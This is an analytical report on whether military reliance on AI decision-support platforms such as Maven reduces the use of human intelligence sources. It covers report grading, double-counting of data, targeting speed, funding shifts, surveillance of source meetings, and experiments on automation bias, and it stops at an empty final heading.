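# Automated analysis and human intelligence sources in military and security decision-making

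## What do human sources provide, and what does automated analysis do?

Military intelligence is information that people have collected, checked and interpreted so that a commander or a government can act on it. It comes from machines such as satellites, drones and radio receivers, and from people such as an agent inside an armed group, a prisoner, an interpreter, or a shopkeeper who has watched the same street for thirty years. Since 2017 the US military has used artificial intelligence to analyze this material, at first to find objects in drone video and now also to link reports, rank possible targets and suggest how to strike them. Other armed forces are doing the same. Such software works best on data that arrives in bulk and in a regular format, unlike a conversation with a shopkeeper. This raises the question of whether relying on the software reduces the use of human sources, and what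 decision-makers lose if it does.

### The collection disciplines

Intelligence staffs divide their work into disciplines according to how they obtain information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), Britain's main intelligence doctrine, gives the standard definitions, most of which are common to NATO. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from electromagnetic emissions, including phone calls, data links and emissions that carry no message, such as radar pulses. Imagery intelligence (IMINT) comes from still pictures and video taken from the ground, ships, aircraft or satellites. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, through recruiting agents, questioning, liaison or conversation. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public material such as websites, broadcasts and commercial maps; the British definition also includes anything a casual observer may lawfully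 see or hear. Writers often group signals and imagery as technical intelligence, although the Ministry reserves that term for the study of foreign weapons and equipment.

A hypothetical compound on the edge of a small town shows how the intelligence disciplines differ. It has a high wall, a gate, a long shed and a smaller building behind it. A satellite image shows the wall, the roofs and four trucks in the yard, and a series of images shows that the trucks come on Tuesdays. An intercept shows that someone inside phones a supply officer in a local militia. A commercial map still labels the compound a customs depot, which it was until six years ago. A neighbour says that a flour merchant rents the shed, that three displaced families sleep in the back building, and that the night watchman has a brother in the militia.

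The neighbour's account offers an innocent explanation for the trucks and the call, which would otherwise make the compound look like a supply base. That explanation isn't certain, because the merchant may be selling flour to the militia and the neighbour may not have been inside since spring. She adds contextual understanding, which is knowledge of what people, places and behaviour mean locally, beyond what a sensor records.

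A human source's account has to be interpreted, as material from every kind of source does. Under *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, a picture becomes imagery intelligence only once an analyst has interpreted it. Similarly, a human source may watch a column of vehicles go by and describe it well without knowing what it was, so a specialist has to work out its significance.

### Capability and intention

An adversary's intention is what it means to do, as distinct from its capability, which is what it could do given factors such as the number and range of its launchers and how quickly its troops can move. NATO's intelligence doctrine *AJP-2(A)* requires staff to catalogue forces and assess their capability. It also requires them to understand the adversary's culture, motivation, perspective and objectives, and to judge how far different parts of the population support each side.

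Sensors are good at detecting capability because equipment has a size, a heat signature and a location. Intentions are found in people's thoughts, conversations and sometimes written orders. Sensors pick up only their outward traces, which often fit several intentions. Troops moving to a border look much the same from above whether their commander plans an invasion, an exercise or a bluff. Someone with access to the commander or the commander's driver may know which it is, and a handler can ask that person follow-up questions. This is the main reason intelligence services value human sources and accept the cost and danger of running them.

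This division is only a tendency. An intercepted call between two generals can reveal a plan better than an agent can, and many reports from human sources are about capability, such as how many trucks left a barracks overnight.

### Agents and people who know a place

A recruited agent works under a service's direction, and the officer who manages the agent is called the handler. The Scottish Government's *Covert human intelligence sources*, a code of practice for public authorities rather than armies, makes the handler responsible each day for dealing with the source, directing the source's activities, recording the information supplied, and monitoring the source's security and welfare. A controller oversees the arrangement. Armed forces have their own structure. In British operations, a staff cell called J2X directs human collection, keeps the register of sources, and stops human collection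 and counter-intelligence from interfering with each other.

Most people who know a place are not run as sources by anyone. They are residents, interpreters, officials, journalists or aid workers, and the term "local source" covers them whether or not an intelligence service runs them. The UK Home Office's *Revised CHIS Code of Practice* (2022) draws a similar line. It excludes from its definition of a covert source members of the public who volunteer information, and certain people who supply it under a professional or statutory duty.

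The line matters in practice because the neighbour of the compound has no handler, register entry or reporting history. Nobody is responsible for ringing her again in the autumn to ask whether the families are still there, or for noticing that her contact with foreign soldiers has put her in danger. What she knows may reach a headquarters through a patrol's notes, a journalist's article or an aid agency's list of shelters, or not at all.

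### How analysts grade and combine reports

Intelligence staff grade each report. Under NATO's system, also called the Admiralty Code, they give it a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | How reliable the source is | Number | How credible the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly true |
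| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

Staff rate the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. They judge the two separately because reliable sources can make honest mistakes or come under hostile control, and unreliable ones are sometimes right. An improbable story from a usually reliable agent is rated B5, and a confirmed fact from an unreliable one is rated E1. For a human source, the letter depends on motive, expertise, access and, above all, track record. For a technical source, it depends on what the sensor can do, whether it is wearing out, and whether an adversary has learned to feed it false signals.

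F6 means that nobody yet has grounds for a judgement, not that the report is worthless. An analyst who wants to use the report must evaluate it. The neighbour's first report would probably start as F6 or F3. If her next few reports proved right, the letter would rise to C or B, and if a drone then filmed sacks of flour coming off the trucks, the number would move towards 1.

Reports that agree with each other can still mislead. Two reports may trace back to the same person, which analysts call circular reporting. The Ministry also warns in *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* that adversaries who know intelligence staff look for agreement between sources may plant the same deception in several of them.

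The need to protect sources makes these traps harder to spot. A report that only one person could have written can get that person killed, so staff remove the identifying detail before they pass it on. Under the College of Policing's *Completing intelligence report*, police staff who need to sanitise a report create a new one with its own reference number, cross-reference the original to it, and store the original securely. Combining several sources in one text also disguises where each part came from, and it may allow a lower classification and so a wider readership. These steps make the document safer, but they leave the reader less able to tell how the source knew something or whether two documents share a source. British doctrine therefore requires intelligence staff to tell recipients when a report is uncorroborated.

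All-source analysis is the stage at which analysts weigh human, technical and open sources against one another. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the picture when some pieces are missing. It draws on secret reports, newspapers, think tanks and the knowledge of diplomats. Under British doctrine, analysts should evaluate contradictory information and not discard it for being different. They may also ask collectors for more information. In the compound example, an analyst would see that the neighbour's account conflicts with the old map, and would ask when she was last inside.

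### What a decision-support system does

That kind of attention is slow, and sensors collect far more than analysts can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. To handle this volume, automated analysis uses software to detect, link, rank, translate or summarise the collected material.

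An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) presents the results of automated analysis to a person who has to make a decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish systems that describe a situation, predict how it will develop, or recommend an action; one system may do any or all of these. Computerised decision aids have existed for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which makes them more adaptable but often makes it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

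The Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform of this type. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and built the current platform.

Maven starts by ingesting data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the figure has since risen significantly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the inputs. Maven also ingests written intelligence reports, according to *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, a UA.News summary of reporting by Defense News. US officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text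 a day. A handler's account of a conversation can therefore enter the system as one document among many.

Next, computer-vision models search video and satellite feeds for objects of interest and mark each possible target with a yellow box, and staff review the labels. The platform then places the different feeds on one map and searches for patterns across them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models that take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. Linking these data can also single out individuals. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that include a person because data on his daily behaviour correlates with that of other suspects.

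Commanders can then use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Language models summarise information for analysts, who type a question in ordinary English or upload documents and receive an answer. Anthropic's model Claude did this work until a dispute over the limits on its military use led the Pentagon to bar the company and turn to others, including OpenAI. Finally, the software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, recommends a ranking, and lets the user order the attack from the same screen.

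For the compound, the images, the intercept, the old map and the neighbour's report all go into that sequence. A model marks four trucks, and the software links the militia phone number to the site. Because the map still shows a customs depot there, the software places the site around the middle of a list of government supply points, with a two-line summary and a proposal to use the nearest armed drone. Whether the summary mentions the families depends on whether anyone typed up what the neighbour said, and on how much weight one report graded F6 carries against a year of images.

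Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol connected the growth with the war against Iran that began in February, and said the platform was going out to all commands and the National Guard Bureau. In March, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO allies also use it.

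### From finding a target to assessing a strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, and the number of steps varies by doctrine. Blanchard and Bruun condense several versions of the cycle into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Second, staff identify and develop targets and choose the means of attack. Third, forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the target again and striking it. Fourth, staff assess the result to inform the next cycle. The second phase includes target vetting, in which intelligence staff review whether the information behind a proposed target is accurate and current.

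AI plays little part so far in setting the goals. Maven is used mostly in the middle of the cycle, in what US officers call "find and fix", and officials credit it with large gains in speed there. According to Klare, it can also go through damage reports after a strike, at the end of the cycle, and produce a new target list within minutes. A local source could contribute at each of these points by explaining what a building is for, who is in it this week, or who was in it when the bomb fell.

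An AI-DSS differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A false identification by an AI-DSS does harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

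Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the term "decision support" assumes the software strengthens the human role, when in many instances it appears to diminish it. A system that ranks targets also influences which ones its user sees at all. Whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Palantir's software can operate between these two modes. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported from conversations with the company in May 2026 that parts of the platform behind Maven can run with a single human step, in which a person approves the target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon.

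## How could reliance on automated analysis reduce the use of human sources?

Automated analysis could reduce the use of human sources indirectly, if analysts give less weight to the human reports they have or intelligence services collect fewer of them. Maven, for example, does not prevent an analyst from telephoning the neighbour of the compound. Five factors could contribute to a reduction: the format of human reports, the speed of decisions, shifts in funding and posts, the choice of what to count, and surveillance that exposes people who meet sources.

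Governments do not publish figures that would help show whether automated analysis reduces the use of human sources, such as the share of target files that cite a human report or the number of active sources before and after a new system is introduced. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from interviews, audits, budgets and history.

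### Format

A program can compare a frame of drone video with thousands of others because every frame is recorded with a time and a position. Notes from a conversation with a resident are harder to compare because they are a page or two of prose, often translated, and may spell the name of one village three ways. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes imagery, signals and open sources as "data-rich, measurable" and clandestine work as harder to speed up.

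Access is a further obstacle, because a handler will not want every Maven user to see a report that could identify its author. The report may stay in a separate system, or staff may share only a sanitised version, which gives readers less reason to believe it. Greg Ryckman, a deputy director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has said that valuable intelligence sits in disconnected systems, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, though he was not speaking specifically about human reports.

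Little on the screen shows that a report is missing, because the map marks each detection with a yellow box but has no mark for a resident whom nobody asked.

Officers can also use software to answer questions they might otherwise have asked local people. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that during the war in Ukraine, US staff used Maven to analyse social media posts for signs that people in some areas were losing the will to fight or turning towards Russia. The results helped them decide where support would do most good. Posts are easy to collect and cover a whole country, but they leave out people who don't post, and people who expect Russian troops to arrive soon may not write what they think.

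Automated analysis can miss human reports that do not fit the columns of a database or that a service keeps out of the system to protect a source. Language models reduce the first problem because they can read free text, but they do not solve the second. An inspector could measure how often reports are missed by sampling target files and checking whether the service held a relevant human report that was not in the file.

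### How repeated data can outweigh a resident

Even when a report from a human source is in the file, analysts may give it too little weight because they have counted other evidence more than once. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

Suppose staff are assessing a building and start with odds of 9 to 1 (a probability of 90%) that it is military. Three feeds then point to military use: a database entry, a label on a satellite image and a summary by a language model. Each is three times as likely to appear if the building is military as if it is not. If the feeds are independent, each multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds become 9 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1.

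Suppose that whoever labelled the image had looked the building up in the database, and that the language model drew on the same entry. All three feeds then repeat one old label. The second and third would have repeated it even if the building's use had since changed, so they add no information. The correct odds are 9 × 3, or 27 to 1.

A resident then reports that the building is a school. Such a report is 50 times as likely for a non-military building as for a military one, so the odds that the building is military are divided by 50.

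| | Feeds treated as independent | One label counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of "military" before her report | 243 to 1 (99.6%) | 27 to 1 (96.4%) |
| Odds of "military" after her report | 4.86 to 1 (83%) | 0.54 to 1 (35%) |

Counting the label three times instead of once raises the estimated probability that the building is military from 96.4% to 99.6%. A commander would treat those figures as much the same, so the mistake is hard to notice until someone contradicts the data. After the resident speaks, staff who counted the label three times still think the building is probably military, while staff who counted it once now think it probably isn't.

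Double-counting has this effect because each copy multiplies the odds again. The two false confirmations multiply them by nine, which cancels much of the resident's factor of 50. Labels are easy to copy, but the resident is one person with one report. With five copies of the label, the probability after her report would be 98%, even though the copies after the first add no information.

The inflated odds also give staff less reason to look for the resident. Suppose forces may strike if the probability is above 80%. Staff who believe the odds are 243 to 1 can work out in advance that even a report this strong would leave the probability above 80%, so a day spent finding her would seem wasted. If they started from 27 to 1, the same report would bring the probability below 80% and stop the strike.

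In practice, analysts would rarely divide the odds by 50 because of a stranger's report. If they divided them by only 5, the probabilities would be 98% and 84%, and the strike would go ahead under either count. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead them to give her report an even smaller factor.

Real feeds usually fall between independent observations and plain copies. To weigh them properly, staff have to trace each one to its origin, which is harder once a platform has merged them. Manson told Hendrix that the public would need to know how many different sources the US military uses to corroborate each target, and how long it takes to make each decision.

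### Speed

Getting an answer from a human source involves several people. An analyst writes the question, a collector finds someone with access, and a handler arranges a safe meeting, perhaps with an interpreter. Someone then writes up the answer and checks that it won't expose the source. The whole process may take hours if a patrol is nearby and weeks if the source is an agent. When forces decide faster than that, the answer arrives too late to affect the decision, and analysts have less reason to ask the next time.

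Maven has shortened the time available. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson in GZERO Media. CSIS cites the same fivefold gain from her book, where an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official described it as an increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

These figures describe how many targets the system can handle, but forces strike far fewer. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that in 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by The Cipher Brief's count, roughly 13,000 in the 38-day air campaign, an average of about 340 a day.

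Fewer people now do this work. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked around the clock, they could spend 29 person-minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, and under six at 5,000. In practice many headquarters share the load, but even 29 minutes is too little time to find a resident to ask about a target.

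Manson concludes that the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding". In GZERO Media, she describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept" on one suggestion after another, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. She also learned that Maven's developers counted six points in a decision where a person was involved. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person had become a supervisor.

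Manson told Hendrix that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, wanted to get around the separation between intelligence and operations and give AI directly to the people who direct the fighting. If operators take their targets directly from the platform, they may bypass the intelligence analysts whose job includes asking for a second source.

CSIS takes the more favourable view that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. The system's records could help settle the matter, because they show who approved what and when. If strikes were approved while a request to a human source was still open, that would be evidence that the check with human sources had been skipped for the sake of speed.

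Time pressure can explain only some failures to consult human sources. It matters most for what officers call dynamic targets, which are moving or were not chosen in advance. When a building has been on a target list for years, there is plenty of time to ask what it is now used for, so haste is a poor explanation if nobody does.

### Money and posts

An intelligence service that buys an automated analysis platform must also pay for the engineers, data specialists and cloud storage to run it. A handler with a few sources produces a handful of reports a month, which looks expensive next to an automated feed that produces thousands of detections a day. If leaders compare the two by volume, they will cut the handler.

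They cannot easily reverse that choice. The US military's basic course in a hard language such as Arabic takes well over a year, and a new linguist still has to learn how people talk in a particular region. A new handler who takes over existing sources may not have their trust. A service may therefore discover what it has lost only when a crisis begins. Critics make this charge about Israel's intelligence staffing before the attack of 7 October 2023.

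The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, according to Kraus. *Here Are All the Big Cuts and Changes Coming to the Army* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the US Army planned to cut $30 million from the Defense Language Institute, its main language school, and $50 million from the Army Geospatial Center, which works on maps and terrain data. The Army was therefore not simply moving money from people to sensors.

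Staffing changes are just as hard to interpret. In its *Letter to the Force*, the U.S. Army announced that command centres would integrate AI and that it was eliminating 1,000 headquarters staff positions. Its stated aim was to fill combat formations with soldiers. An earlier restructuring in 2024 cut about 3,000 posts from special operations forces and added about 7,500 troops elsewhere, including in five task forces with stronger cyber, intelligence and long-range strike units. KERO's *US Army cutting thousands of jobs in revamp* quotes Army secretary Christine Wormuth as saying the Army was moving away from counterterrorism and counterinsurgency to prepare for large-scale combat. Counterinsurgency relies heavily on interpreters and informants, so the Army could lose local knowledge through this shift even if it had never bought any AI.

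Complaints about human collection are also older than Maven. In The Cipher Brief's *The Consequences of Eroding Human Intelligence Collection* (2016), a 31-year CIA veteran argued that the core mission and values of America's clandestine human intelligence services were eroding.

Attributing a decline in the use of human sources to automation would require more specific evidence, such as a planning document that justifies cutting linguists or handlers because software now does their work. Such a document would most likely concern translation. Software at the National Security Agency identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sort through millions of intercepts. But an interpreter from the area may also know that a phrase that sounds like a threat is a local joke.

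### What gets counted

Leaders need some measure of progress, and the easiest to adopt is one the system already records, such as targets found, targets struck or minutes per target. Units then have a reason to improve that figure, which gets worse when a resident says that a building is not a military site.

The best-known precedent is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, US secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, brought management methods from the carmaker Ford to the Pentagon. His Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System tied spending to specific missions and used systems analysis to compare programmes with the same goal. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes the system as an attempt to bring order to a divided bureaucracy. In Vietnam, where holding ground meant little, the count of enemy dead became the measure of success.

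The body count was unreliable because units exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have shown little about how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Douglas Kinnard, a US general turned historian, later found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure, so officers evidently kept supplying figures they didn't believe in.

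American planners also tried to measure conditions in the villages. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, US advisers rated each hamlet on matters such as enemy presence and government control, and a computer compiled the results. Some advisers knew their districts well, but the system kept their ratings without most of the reasons behind them. The ratings were also partly guesswork and open to manipulation.

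Similar habits continued after Vietnam. Gallitelli cites the writer Jon Krakauer, who found that the Pentagon tracked progress in Iraq and Afghanistan by insurgents killed and operations completed. David Kilcullen, a specialist in counterinsurgency, objected that such counts don't measure whether local people support the government or whether it can govern. Gallitelli still sees a use for some numbers. He cites Christopher Lawrence, who drew on a database of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991 and found force ratios and casualty estimates useful for understanding who wins. Those measures suit battles between two armies better than conflicts over the loyalty of local people.

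During the war in Iran, US Central Command published running totals of targets struck. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the host Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, compared such figures with the old body counts. Manson has quoted the former defence secretary Jim Mattis, who said that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. In April 2026 she noted that the United States had not yet achieved the aims it had set, despite the number of strikes.

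A strike total is harder to inflate than the body counts used in Vietnam, because forces know what they fired and where it landed. But the total doesn't show whether each building was correctly identified on the target list. A command that valued local knowledge might also report how many targets its staff removed after someone checked with a person on the ground. If a unit's standing depends only on its strike total, its staff have little incentive to make or record these removals.

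### Surveillance of people who meet sources

Adversaries also use automated analysis, and can find spies with it. An intelligence officer who leaves an embassy passes cameras, carries a phone, pays by card and books hotels. Software can combine these records to work out whom she met. Some of those people then come to harm, and others hear about it and refuse to talk.

The FBI calls this threat ubiquitous technical surveillance, which it defines as widespread data collection and analysis to connect people with things, events or locations. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a case from 2018. A hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched people enter and leave the US Embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number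 to obtain call records and location data, then used the city's camera system to follow the official and see whom the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and killed some of them.

That hacker could have done all this without AI by watching the footage himself, but automation removes the labour, so an adversary can follow many officials at once and search old footage for earlier meetings. The Inspector General warned in 2022 that advances in facial recognition and data mining had made it easier than ever to identify FBI personnel and operations. Anonymous records offer limited protection. The auditors cite researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found in 2015 that four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder in 90% of cases.

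Some FBI and CIA officials have called the threat "existential". The FBI now ranks it among its highest risks, but the auditors found that its advanced courses on the subject were optional and had room for few students. The neighbour of the compound has had no training. If a foreign officer rings her mobile, the call may leave a record that the militia can buy or steal.

The danger from this route is the best documented of the five, but outsiders can't tell how much it has reduced collection, because only the services know how many meetings their officers have cancelled or how many people have turned them down. The services may also adapt, for example by having officers meet sources less often or in third countries, which would reduce the number of reports without ending them.

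### Why automation might increase the use of human sources

Some analysts expect the opposite effect. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, begin with the economic idea that when one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. They apply this idea to prediction, meaning filling in missing information from available data, which machine learning makes easier. A decision also requires judgement about what matters and what is worth risking. More predictions call for more judgement, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to become more important in war.

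They do not expect this everywhere. Their answer depends on how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined goal | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

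The compound belongs in the top right. The instruction to find militia supply points is clear enough to automate, but the data on the compound are sparse and six years out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that even junior staff will need to understand the local context and assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable.

Automation could also give analysts the time to do so. Cukor said in 2026 that before these tools his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS. Better records can also raise questions that only local people can answer. When US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's software in 2011, they found that they had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Kraus. Someone could then ask residents why the earlier raids had not resolved the problem.

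RAND's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* (2026) applies the economic argument to spies, in response to the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that "human spies in the field will become rare". RAND replies that sharp satellite images give less of an advantage now that anyone with a credit card can order them. An agent who knows what a leader intends, or who can reach a computer network with no outside connection, remains scarce. As forged calls and documents multiply, services will also need people who can tell which are genuine. RAND accepts that AI will "supercharge surveillance", but expects old methods such as dead drops, where an agent leaves material at a hidden spot for collection, to gain value as digital messages become less trustworthy. Dead drops are still exposed to surveillance, because the officer has to pass cameras to reach the spot.

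The two arguments can be reconciled. Goldfarb and Lindsay's "judgement" belongs to the officer who decides what is worth doing, whereas a resident supplies data. *Prediction and Judgment*, their 2022 article, says that good data also becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, and this would include a resident's reports. They add that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war. Human reports can therefore become more valuable while services use fewer of them, because a headquarters may not notice what information it lacks or may not be able to get it in time.

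Much therefore depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. They can check each target more carefully, process more targets, or run a smaller staff. The 20-person cell and the rise to 5,000 targets a day suggest the second and third, though neither figure measures how carefully staff checked each target. If requests to human sources per target rose after a command began using Maven, Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that software would make people more valuable would look right there. If requests per target fell while the number of targets grew, the software would have taken those people's place.

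## Do people trust machine output over human reports?

Experiments have not shown that people generally trust a machine more than a person. In some studies, participants follow wrong machine advice (automation bias). In others, they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). The result seems to depend on whether people can check the answer themselves, how well tested they think the adviser is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

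Automation bias covers two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Loss of skill is a slower effect, in which someone who has relied on a machine for months can no longer do the task well without it. The military experiments have mostly tested errors of commission.

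### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Participants used features such as the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide and could see only part of the aircraft.

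After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answers. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. They may have expected a half-trained analyst to make more mistakes than a half-trained program.

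Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after getting advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
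| Experience (using AI, programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with no background in AI distrust it, beginners are impressed by it, and experienced users know when to question it. Confidence in the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

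These percentages measure reliance, which is sensible when the advice is right. Among participants who had done badly during practice, only about half of the changes prompted by an algorithm were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. The participants were members of the public playing a game, with no training in the job and no lives at stake.

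### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to a wrong AI answer, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

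The cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5%) as after human advice (6.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. But they changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested (8.5%) as when it was not (4.6%).

Training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the comparison can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Cadets are also not yet officers or experienced intelligence analysts.

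Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They describe limiting the analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets received any AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. If so, a cadet who chose the right answer and kept it after the AI gave the same one would count as having rejected the advice.

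### When military personnel discount the machine

Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made targeting decisions on a close replica of a decision-support system in military use. The paper reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations.

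This experiment had the most realistic participants and software of the group, and it is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve all of the software's suggestions. But no lives were at stake in the simulated strikes, and participants who know they are being studied may take more care than they would late in a night shift.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested whether AI labels affected the decisions of 81 officer cadets in Australia. The cadets watched short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot with a remote-controlled gun. The stranger might carry a rifle, a camera or a phone, and the video had correct AI labels, incorrect ones or none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted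 what they could see.

That result probably doesn't apply to a building seen from above. A cadet can see whether a man is holding a rifle, but an analyst looking at the roof of the compound can't see whether families are sleeping under it. Because analysts have less evidence of their own to check the label against, they have less reason to overrule it.

Trusting a machine too much or too little can be fatal. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, which Horowitz and Kahn attribute partly to errors in the automated system and a habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

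Reducing aversion is therefore useful only if people accept more good advice without also accepting more bad advice. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations made its participants more thoughtful, but a civilian experiment found a drawback. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Showing sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but it reduced reliance on wrong ones. An analyst may gain more from a link to the original report than from a fluent explanation of why a building is suspicious.

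### Language models as analytic aids

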